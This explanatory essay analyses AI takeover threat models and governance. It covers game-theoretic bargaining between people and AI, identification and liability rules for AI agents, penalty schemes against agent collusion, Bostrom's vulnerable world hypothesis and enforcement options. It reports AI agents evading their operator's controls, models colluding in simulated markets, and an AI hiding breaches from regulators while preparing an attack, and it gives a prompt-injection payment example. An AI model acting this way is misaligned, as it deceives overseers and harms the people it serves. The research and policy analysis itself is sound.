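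The two models give different results about patience because they assume different rewards for victory. Salib and Goldstein give the winner of a war a single payoff, while Saklakov gives the winner an endless income. The endless income seems more realistic, since an AI that had taken over would presumably keep producing things. But Saklakov also assumes that the AI always wins. If half of all attacks failed and ended in shutdown, an attack in the first row would be worth 49.5, slightly less than peace, even if attacking had no cost.

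Legal rights and trade could both raise the value of peace in this model. If a law cut the risk of shutdown in the first row from 1% to 0.1%, peace would be worth about 91. If trade also raised the AI's income to 10% above what it could earn alone, peace would be worth about 100, and the AI would have no reason to attack. But if taking people's land, energy and computers doubled its income, an attack would be worth 198 before costs, and a 10% gain from trade would be far too small to keep the peace. Peace therefore depends on both the AI's gains from trade and its income after a takeover.

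### Bargains while power is shifting

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight wars that leave both sides with less to divide. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having a 50% chance of winning. Each side's expected share from fighting is 40% of the original resources, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

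One of Fearon's answers is that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to respect the division later. Suppose the AI will soon have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 72% from fighting, so it would reject any division that left people more than 28%. People can expect 40% if they fight now. The AI may sincerely offer them 45% permanently, but nobody could hold it to that offer once it was stronger. If only the later division matters, people do better to strike first when they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise above 75%.

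Some historians explain the First World War in this way. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem because it creates new wealth as well as dividing what exists. Trade does make a good bargain possible, but it doesn't ensure that people get one. If trade raised the total from 100 to 150, and a war would end that trade, the stronger AI could still expect only 72 from fighting, so a bargain could leave people with up to 78, far more than the 40 they could expect from fighting now. But people could expect only 8 from fighting later, so the AI might insist on a deal that left them with 9.

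Traders rely on courts to enforce their contracts. Salib and Goldstein expect this to work for AI systems too, because judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow existing law. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, and governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their contracts become worthless.

Court rulings still depend on someone being able to enforce them. If AI systems ran the banks, the power stations and the computers that the police use, a court could rule against those systems only as long as the systems allowed it. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither humans nor AI systems can credibly promise not to capture the courts, and that these rights would do little good once people had no comparative advantage. Courts can therefore support a peace that both sides already have reason to keep, but probably couldn't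 preserve it after one side lost that reason.

### Several AI systems

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They suggest that copies of the first very capable system might share its goals, and that its existence might discourage investment in others. Copies of one model did act together against Hugging Face. But the leading companies have stayed so close to one another that several AI players seem at least as likely as one.

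Saklakov argues that there is no stable peace with a single AI if Δ is zero or more and both sides know it, because people would shut the AI down before it could strike. Saklakov conjectures that if even one of several AI systems has a Δ of zero or more, every equilibrium involves some conflict. The paper proves nothing about games with more than one AI, but supports the conjecture by analogy with a security dilemma in which one aggressive party draws the others into war. It also credits Salib and Goldstein with an argument about many players, although their published model has only two.

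If the conjecture is right, adding systems makes peace less likely. If each of ten systems independently has a 5% chance of gaining from an attack, the chance that at least one would gain is about 40%.

In the trade game, one system's motive to attack could spread to others. Suppose ten AI systems trade with people, and each thinks that every other system has a 1% chance per year of attacking and ending trade for everyone. Each system then expects about a 9% chance per year that another system will end trade. At a discount rate of 5%, peace is the better choice only if a system's yearly gain from trade is at least about 14% of the value of an attack, instead of 5%. A system that gains 10% would keep the peace if it were the only one, but here it does better to attack first. A system that gains 20% still prefers peace, so the conflict doesn't necessarily spread to everyone.

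Other AI systems could also remove the attacker's motive. If systems with property to protect helped people resist, and cut the attacker's chance of success to 50%, the attacker in the first row of Saklakov's results would no longer gain by attacking. The other systems might join the attack instead, but each would get a smaller share. Ten systems that split 5,000 would get 500 each, an amount each could earn in 167 trades. The conjecture is therefore most plausible when one system can win before the others react.

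People don't act as a single group either. Saklakov notes that rival groups might bid for an AI's loyalty, and an AI with the right to make contracts could sell its help to one group against another.

### Whether property would pay for a takeover

Legal rights meant to keep an AI from attacking people could instead help it prepare an attack. The AI could keep its contracts for years, spend its earnings on chips, weapons and political influence, and attack once people could no longer hurt it.

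Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks as soon as it can, so rights at worst delay the war. They accept that a later war could be harder for people to win. But they think an AI would have to become extraordinarily powerful before it could attack with almost no losses and had almost nothing to gain from trade.

This argument is more convincing the more likely an early war is. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning that war, and granting rights would prevent it but carry a 30% chance of eventually producing an AI that attacks and is certain to win. If war is certain without rights, granting them raises people's chance of survival from 60% to 70%. If war is only 50% likely without rights, granting them lowers that chance from 80% to 70%.

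The second reply is that rights make regulation possible, because an AI with property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. AI systems might also have to report how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. Breaking these rules might do no immediate harm, so the penalty would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control. But regulators would have to detect the breach, and an AI preparing an attack would try hardest to hide the most serious ones.

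People could also set up a system to destroy something that an AI values more than they do, such as the world's ability to make advanced chips, if the AI attacks. If this cut the value of an attack from 5,000 to 2,500, the minimum number of trades would fall from 1,667 to 834. But people might trigger the system by mistake, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights by the time the first moderately powerful system arrives, and preferably earlier, because people may not recognise that moment. They think early rights would add little danger while people could still control the systems, and might help to establish peaceful expectations. The decision could be hard to reverse once AI systems were part of everyday business, but Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw the rights after a serious attack. The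 prospect of withdrawal makes an early grant less risky for people but also less valuable to an AI. If people could withdraw every system's rights after a scare caused by one, each system would expect fewer years of trade and would have to earn more per year to prefer peace.

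## Identification, liability and market rules for AI agents

A regulator can't fine an AI agent or stop it from trading without knowing which agent broke the rules and who is responsible for it. This is harder to work out for AI agents than for people or companies, because one agent can run as a thousand copies, hand part of its work to other agents it creates, and disappear when the job is done.

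Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare AI agent safety to road safety. Driving lessons make people better drivers, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Number plates connect each car to somebody who can answer for it. AI agents would similarly need identifiers that lead to a responsible person or company, records of what they have done, reputations that others can check before dealing with them, and a way to cut them off.

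### One bad payment, from detection to redress

Suppose a hotel's AI agent orders €3,000 of linen from a supplier's agent. Using a trick known as prompt injection, the supplier's agent has hidden an instruction in its order form that makes the hotel's agent pay €30,000 instead.

Before trading, the hotel's agent would have checked the other agent's ID. The ID doesn't have to show the owner's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

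The hotel might catch the payment before it goes out if it uses software that pauses the agent until a person approves anything unusual. Otherwise, a bookkeeper may notice the payment the next morning and report the supplier's ID. If three other hotels have reported the same ID, investigators can see a pattern that no single hotel could. If a helper agent wrote the hidden instruction, investigators should be able to use its ID to trace the agent that created it.

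The payment company can then suspend that one agent. If it doesn't yet know which agents are dangerous but handles agents' payments through a separate channel, it can close that channel and let people go on paying as usual. The hotel can get its money back most easily if both sides agreed beforehand to reverse any payment that an independent party found to result from manipulation. If the supplier has already spent the money, the intermediary can give a court the supplier's name, and the hotel can sue.

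Each of these steps can fail. Thieves can steal IDs, and a hotel that expects refunds may supervise its agent less carefully. Certificates of good conduct can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Anonymity also protects whistleblowers, so a rule that tied every agent to a name could expose them.

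Tracing an attack to the agents behind it can be slow even when their operator cooperates. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. IDs on the agents' traffic might have shortened that delay, but only if agents that were already evading OpenAI's controls had kept using them.

Reputation is of little use if an agent can escape a bad one by taking a new identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that agents deposit money before they accept important tasks. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating, has a 50% chance of being caught, and keeps the 100 even if caught. If it can then take a new identity for free, it loses nothing by cheating. If it forfeits its deposit when caught, cheating loses money on average once the deposit is above 200.

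### Who pays for the harm

Once investigators know whose agent caused the harm, a court has to decide who pays. According to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but the questions are harder when an operator loses control of an agent. The easier cases resemble one from 2024, when a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given him wrong advice about a discount.

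Under a negligence rule, an operator pays for harm its agent causes only if the operator was careless, which is hard to prove when nobody knows why the agent acted as it did. Under strict liability, the operator pays whether or not it was careless. This gives operators a reason to take precautions that a court might not think to demand, but it may also discourage people from using agents that do more good than harm. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness, and it counts software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

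Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm is larger than the operator's wealth. Suppose a safety check costs €10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €10 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The check prevents an average of €50,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company with only €1 million to lose saves itself €5,000 a year and will skip the check. If the law required the company to insure against the full €10 million, its insurer would have a reason to insist on the check or charge more without it.

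Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to play this role, and to refuse cover to agents without proper controls. But insurers would need to know how often agents fail, and there is little past data. Responsibility may also be spread over many agents, none of which caused the harm alone. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable without dividing the blame among its employees. A similar rule could treat a group of agents as one entity, provided somebody can tell which agents belong to it. No insurance fund could cover a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, so for the worst attacks liability can at best encourage operators to be careful beforehand.

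### General capability from many agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want such rules for another reason. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of cooperating agents, none of which is generally capable by itself. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test.

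For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, and a third write code to analyse them, while a fourth coordinates the work and writes the report. Businesses have good reason to work this way because the best models are too expensive for most routine tasks. Shared communication standards also make it easier for agents from different makers to find one another and divide the work. Such a network could become much more capable when somebody adds a better coordinator, and tests of the individual agents wouldn't reveal the change.

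The hypothesis relied partly on the weaknesses of single models, which have since improved. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models couldn't manage software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. A single generally capable system therefore now looks more likely. But using cheap specialists still saves money, and the message board at OpenAI showed that agents can pool their work without anyone planning it.

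Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. Market rules would keep agents in a controlled environment, where they could reach bank accounts or the internet only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have to meet minimum standards, such as having a reliable off switch. Independent overseers would watch the whole market for groups of agents that solve problems no member could solve alone. Outside the market, governments would set liability rules and stop any one group from gathering too much computing power.

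These layers could fail together because market rules, overseers and courts would all rely on the same IDs and activity records. The controlled environment also becomes harder to control as it becomes more useful. An agent that can't pay a real bill is safe but not very useful, and every gateway that lets it pay one could also let it escape the environment. People could approve each important action, but a busy market might produce far more requests than they could read.

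### Rules with penalties attached

A company can tell its agents not to collude, but an agent may ignore the instruction if collusion helps it reach its goal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes backing such instructions with a "governance graph", a published chart that shows the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the behaviour that moves it between them. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, applies the published penalties and records each one. Agents that behave well can return to good standing.

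The chart of standings an agent can hold has to suit the market. If the only standings are active and suspended, a small pricing oddity brings the same penalty as a cartel. Adding standings between these allows milder responses to minor violations, but makes the rules harder to understand and to set correctly.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that checking a set of rules and monitoring each agent's compliance is much easier than checking how agents behave together. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might misbehave in a way that neither agent would alone. The rules need checking only once, after which someone has to monitor a thousand agents. The paper's proof shows that if the penalty for breaking the rules is larger than anything an agent could gain by it, no agent does better by breaking them alone. The proof doesn't cover agents that collude to break the rules. It also assumes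 that every violation is penalized, and its condition on the size of the penalty can't be met if an agent could take over the world, because no fine is larger than that gain.

### An experiment with two firms

In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a simulated Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits, and they kept notes on their plans.

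They could still collude by dividing the market. Suppose firm A makes one product for $40 a unit and another for $50, firm B's costs are the reverse, and each product's price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. If the firms compete in both products, each earns a profit of about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each earns $900, and customers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63.

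Dividing the market is therefore worth about $178 a round to each firm. To deter it, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require that the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, be at least as large as this gain. Their lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or $315 here, so it would have to be imposed at least 57% of the time. Their highest fine was the whole profit, which would have to be imposed only about 20% of the time.

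The market ran 90 times under each of three sets of rules. Three of the six pairings used two copies of the same model, and the other three used models from two different companies. A score from 0 to 4 measured how much more the firms specialised than they would under competition, and how much more one firm dominated each product.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
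| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced the average score in all six pairings, mostly through actual penalties rather than the threat of them. At least one firm received a warning or worse in 81 of the 90 runs, and the Controller imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

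Using models from different companies didn't prevent collusion. Without rules, GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average score of 3.6, higher than any pair of identical models. Different models can still arrive at the same profitable arrangement, even though they may be less likely to share a flaw.

The effect of the penalties is less certain. Each round, firms received notices with their standing and instructions to diversify, which may have helped even without the fines. A fourth group with notices but no penalties would have separated the two effects. The Oracle also looked for specialisation and market dominance, which the collusion score measures, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but this includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

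The approach should work best in markets that resemble the simulation, such as electricity or advertising auctions, where a regulator can see every bid and estimate what competition would produce. It is much less useful against a rogue AI that hides its actions and doesn't care about money. Firms in the experiment also couldn't leave and return under another name.

Even in a suitable market, agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do, while Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be public so that anyone can check them. A regulator could publish its prohibitions and penalties but show the triggers only to independent inspectors.

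### Cascades among obedient agents

Penalties for breaking the rules don't help when every agent follows the rules. On 6 May 2010, a fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of American share futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price later. The program followed its owner's instruction to aim for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them with each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones share index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which may have made the market more fragile.

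At 2:45 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, a large-scale version of the refund in the hotel example.

A simple model shows why a short pause in trading can help. Suppose a price falls by 1%, and the sales this triggers push it down by another *k*%, which triggers more sales in the same proportion. The total fall is 2% if *k* is 0.5, and 10% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is one or more, the fall continues until the sellers run out or somebody intervenes. A pause gives people time to notice that the price is wrong and to buy, which brings *k* down.

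Speed limits similarly leave more time between reactions. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent, an agent that sends 100 messages pays 10 cents, while one that sends a million pays $1,000. If monitoring picked up a sudden rise in activity, the market could raise this tax, then limit the fastest agents, and finally pause all nonessential activity.

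Badly designed halts can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the market closed. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators withdrew it that week. If hospitals relied on AI agents to order medicine, stopping those agents could do more damage than stopping a stock exchange for five seconds.

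Cascades can happen outside finance too. Like a computer worm, a message could hijack each agent that reads it and make the agent send it on. Chan and colleagues suggest closing the agents' channel until somebody has removed the message. Separate markets would also slow the spread, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that a crisis in an agent market could spread to the ordinary economy if the two have any useful connection.

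### Rules in place by December 2026

Most existing rules for agents are voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations to decide which actions, especially irreversible ones, need a person's approval. Related Singaporean guidance recommends running an agent's off switch on a separate system that the agent can't alter. The EU's AI Act will legally require that people can stop AI systems in high-risk uses, once that part of the law applies.

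NIST, the US standards agency, has consulted companies on agent security. Microsoft wanted people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions. Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked detailed permissions for AI agents as the third most important AI security priority, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident information.

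Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 later set out ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity and stability when many agents interact. Practices for single agents are fairly well developed, because many come from ordinary computer security, but those for groups of agents are still mostly being researched. The principles deal with agents that malfunction or are misused or taken over. They don't cover agents that work as designed but pursue misaligned goals, though such agents are central to whether a world of many AI systems would be safe.

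### Agents that do not register

Rogue AIs and criminals' agents have no reason to register, but registration can still hinder them because other people can refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. Banks could deny them accounts, cloud companies could refuse to rent them computers, and online services could slow them down or turn them away. A rogue AI that can't rent computers will usually grow more slowly, which gives the majority longer to find it.

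Checking AI agents' IDs works only if enough businesses take part. If nine cloud companies check IDs and a tenth doesn't, unregistered agents will use the tenth. A rogue AI could also pay a person to register for it, or pose as a person, since tests meant to tell people from machines are unreliable. Either method could still expose the AI, because the person might report it or the disguise might fail.

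Investigators can trace some agents that nobody registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive mark in text that an agent will read. The company that supplies the agent's model can then search its records for the mark and find the customer. If the owner might filter out a marked phrase, investigators can put the mark in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also spoils the agent's work. In tests, marked phrases worked almost perfectly when owners didn't try to evade detection, and marks in the meaning held up against attempts to remove them. The method doesn't work for an open-weight model run on its owner's machine, because no supplier has records to search.

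Registration is most useful against agents that need ordinary businesses and least useful against a rogue AI that already has its own computers and money. For registration to work, someone must also be able to cut an agent off from banks and cloud companies everywhere. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture that system and use it against others.

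## How many should hold powerful AI, and who enforces the rules

A body able to cut any AI agent off from every bank and cloud company could stop many attacks, but whoever captured it would have enormous power over everyone else. The same trade-off applies to the number of companies and states that hold powerful AI. Adding holders raises the chance that one of them will cause a disaster, but having fewer makes each one more dangerous because there are fewer others to resist it.

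### The risk that each holder adds

Suppose each holder has a probability *h* per year of causing a disaster that people can't recover from, either by attacking or by losing control of its AI. If there are *n* holders and their risks are independent, the chance of no disaster in *T* years is (1 − *h*)^(*nT*). With a yearly risk of 0.1% per holder, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for 50 years is about 61% with ten holders and less than 1% with a hundred.

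The result changes if the risks aren't independent or if they fall over time. The figures below are the chances of no disaster in 50 years, and each holder's risk starts at 0.1% a year.

| Holders | Independent risks | Half of the risk shared | Risk halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 61% | 76% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 8% | 24% |

Holders share a risk when one cause would affect all of them, such as a flaw in a training method that everybody uses. If all their risk were shared, 100 holders would be no more dangerous than one. But holders can also make one another more dangerous. A government with nine rivals that might attack has more reason to strike first than a government with one, so *h* could rise with *n*. The true chance would then be lower than the table gives for independent risks.

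Over a long enough period, whether each holder's yearly risk of causing a disaster falls matters more than the number of holders. If that risk stays at 0.1%, even a single holder has only a 37% chance of going 1,000 years without a disaster. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, ten holders have an 86% chance of never causing one. Better defences and better alignment could both lower the risk. Cutting each holder's risk to a tenth helps as much as cutting the number of holders to a tenth.

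The danger from having too few holders is harder to quantify. Suppose a lone holder would have a 2% chance per year of making itself a permanent dictator, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of holders, because each one helps to resist the others. The total yearly risk is then roughly 0.1% × *n* + 2%/*n*. This risk is 2.1% with either one holder or 20, and is lowest, at 0.9%, with four or five.

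These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But even the best number of holders in this example leaves a 36% chance of disaster over 50 years, so choosing the right number isn't enough. People would also have to make each holder safer and make it harder for any holder to dominate.

The number of holders also differs by capability. Three companies have traded the overall lead since 2024, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. A treaty among five governments could limit the newest capabilities to five holders while thousands of people had slightly older ones. If those older capabilities were enough to cause a disaster, the treaty would do little to prevent it.

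### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case for strict control is strongest if a technology makes mass destruction easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

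Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But the physicists who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction didn't know that bombs would be hard to make. If they had been easy to make, people would have destroyed many cities even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated glass.

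Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

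Easy weapons are only one way for the world to be vulnerable. A technology might also give a large advantage to whichever state strikes first, tempt millions of people to do small amounts of harm that add up to a catastrophe, or have a terrible effect that nobody expected. A world with many AI holders could face any of these problems, and only the problem of easy weapons involves people who want to destroy civilisation.

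Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment doesn't stop them. He thinks more than one person in a million may be like this, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

Persuading half of a group of would-be attackers to give up would help little. Suppose the group has 8,000 members, and a new weapon might require anywhere from one to 8,000 attackers to devastate civilisation, with each doubling in that range equally likely. Reducing the group to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the weapon requires more than 4,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 8%. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5 or 10%.

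He therefore considers two much stronger measures. Preventive policing would let states intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. Global governance would stop states from attacking one another, and would compel a state to police its own citizens if its failure endangered everyone.

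If governments wait for clear evidence of a black ball before building such a system, they might be too late. The system would take years to build, and Bostrom thinks the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he accepts that this would still make oppression more likely.

### Objections to Bostrom's remedy

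The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already visible, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball would by definition break the past pattern.

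Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because people can imagine unlikely disasters that only a world government could prevent as well as ones that only a world government could cause. Bostrom says almost nothing about the second kind because he thinks people already know the dangers of surveillance and world government. Hanson replies that there may be dangers nobody has thought of, just as there may be unknown benefits.

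The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a random draw. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so researchers could map these connections and roughly locate the dangerous technologies before anyone reaches them. Governments could then watch a few kinds of laboratory instead of everybody. The map would be enormous, though, and it could also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology. Ćirković concedes that some of the worst dangers may be social effects that are very hard to predict.

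He also objects that repression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example isn't evidence of how large the effect is, but the effect matters most when policing is unreliable. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters but stopped 90% of plots, successful attacks would still fall by 80%. If it stopped only 40%, they would rise by 20%.

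Bostrom's remedy, universal surveillance, would as imagined employ many officers, some of whom might refuse an unjust order or tell a journalist about it. A government with obedient AI could run the same system with very few people. Better AI would therefore make the surveillance cheaper and more reliable, but it would also remove one of the main protections against abuse.

### Obedient AI and concentrated power

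Having many holders of powerful AI would be dangerous even if alignment were solved. Suppose several companies learn to build AI that reliably obeys its operators and can improve itself. Any of them could order its AI to hide, grow stronger and seize power. If whoever attacked first would win, even a holder that preferred peace might attack for fear that another would attack first. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, so nobody can punish a cheat later. A handful of governments might avoid disaster, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but 100 holders probably couldn't do so for long.

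This argument assumes both that the first holder can't stop others from building similar systems and that a later holder can defeat everyone by attacking first. These assumptions are in tension, because if such an attack is possible, the first holder could presumably have used it to prevent any rivals from appearing. Both could still be right if the first holder hesitates to launch an attack that might kill millions of people and a less scrupulous later holder doesn't. The argument also assumes that attack has a large advantage over defence, but outside biology the evidence for that is mixed.

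Very capable AI advisers might also help holders avoid a war. If every holder's AI predicted that fighting would leave them all worse off, the holders could divide the gains from peace instead. But if an adviser accurately predicted that its holder would win easily, the advice would make war more likely.

Letting only a few people control obedient AI has its own dangers. They could use it as a weapon or to make a dictatorship permanent. They could also gradually hand their decisions over to it until nobody could take control back. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes risks from a transition, which end when the transition does, from risks from a state of affairs, which last as long as that state does. The risk in building the first highly capable AI is mostly a transition risk. The risk that somebody will misuse obedient AI continues year after year, and even well-intentioned operators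 may be succeeded by people who want to misuse it.

Vitalik Buterin considers this kind of concentration one of the main dangers of AI. For *My techno-optimism*, he ran nine informal polls online. In each one, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single company, government or international body monopolize it. His respondents aren't typical of the public, but their answers suggest that a plan for one central project would meet strong opposition.

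*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such a group might take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty before the government or army began to use them. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan a coup and design new weapons. The paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders look for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several groups that can check one another.

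These proposals suggest that the number of people who can block a dangerous use of AI matters as much as the number who hold the AI. Suppose ten officials each have a 1% chance of wanting to use AI for a coup in a given year. If any one of them can give the order, the yearly risk is nearly 10%. If seven of the ten have to agree, and they decide independently, the risk is close to zero. Requiring seven votes would also allow most justified uses. If each official approved a necessary defence 90% of the time, at least seven would approve it 99% of the time, but all ten would approve it only 35% of the time.

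One country could therefore have a single AI project without giving any one person control of it. The calculation fails if a president appoints all ten officials for their loyalty, or if engineers can run the system without asking them. The arrangement also doesn't protect people in other countries, since all ten officials might approve an attack on a foreign rival.

Another option is to build AI that does not obey any particular person. Somewhat like a constitutional court, it would follow general principles and resist anyone who tried to use it to seize power. This deals directly with the danger of a coup, but the principles would have to be right from early on, because a system built to resist its operators would also resist their attempts to correct it. Countries with obedient AI might also use it against countries that had given up control of theirs. A less ambitious option is AI that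 obeys most ordinary instructions but refuses to help with a coup, which would be easier to correct.

### Three forms of enforcement

Any limit on who may hold powerful AI, or on what they may do with it, needs an enforcer. The enforcer has to detect violations, decide how to respond, and carry out the response. An attacker could try to capture the enforcer at any of these stages.

| | Dominant state or coalition | Network of mutual watchers | AI built jointly by rivals |
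|---|---|---|---|
| **Detects with** | Spies, satellites and inspectors | Automatic monitors that many parties run | Access to both sides' computers |
| **Decides by** | Orders from political leaders | Public rules agreed in advance | The AI's reading of a treaty |
| **Acts through** | Sanctions, sabotage or war | Other watchers that disable the offender | Direct control of chips and machines |
| **Main route to capture** | A coup or a change of government | A flaw hidden in common software or chips | A secret goal added in training |

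**A dominant state or coalition** could start soonest, because governments already have spies, inspectors and armies. Bostrom accepts that, for his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it could impose order on everyone else in an emergency. No state is that strong today. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, and China has nuclear weapons. Trying to gain such dominance might provoke the war that dominance was supposed to prevent, or the mutual sabotage that some strategists expect.

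A coalition that included both countries would face less resistance, and each member could object if another abused the coalition's power. But it would act more slowly, and one member might protect its own companies from punishment. Bostrom warns that if the coalition became a world government, it would be a single point of failure. If a destructive ideology or a small group captured it, no rival country would remain to show people that a better system was possible.

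**A network of mutual watchers** is meant to avoid putting anyone in charge. Peterson and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a defence against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, machines that can arrange matter atom by atom. Detecting such weapons would require very close monitoring of small laboratories, and Peterson and colleagues would expect a government to abuse that monitoring. If everyone could watch everyone else, including the government, abuse would be harder, but nobody would have any privacy.

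They prefer automatic monitors that show people nothing unless a laboratory does something on a list agreed in advance. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried a similar approach with a programme called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, which officials could read only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with one that lacked these protections. So the technology can protect privacy, but that isn't enough if one agency can remove the protection.

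In the proposed network, many different parties would run the watchers, which would also watch each other. If one watcher stopped following the rules, the others would take physical action against it early. Peterson and colleagues want the design to be public and every party to switch its part on at the same time. The most dangerous period would come before then, when a side that was ready early might attack its unprotected rivals, or rivals who feared this might attack it first. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer to this challenge".

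The network also depends on computers that nobody can secretly control. Mathematical proofs can rule out many flaws in software, but they don't help if a manufacturer has hidden a trapdoor in the chip. Peterson and colleagues describe a processor that inspectors could check under an electron microscope, but it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one. They also say that companies rarely adopt a security measure that reduces performance by even 3%. If most of the watchers used the same cheaper chip, one trapdoor could disable them together, just as a shared flaw could blind several AI monitors.

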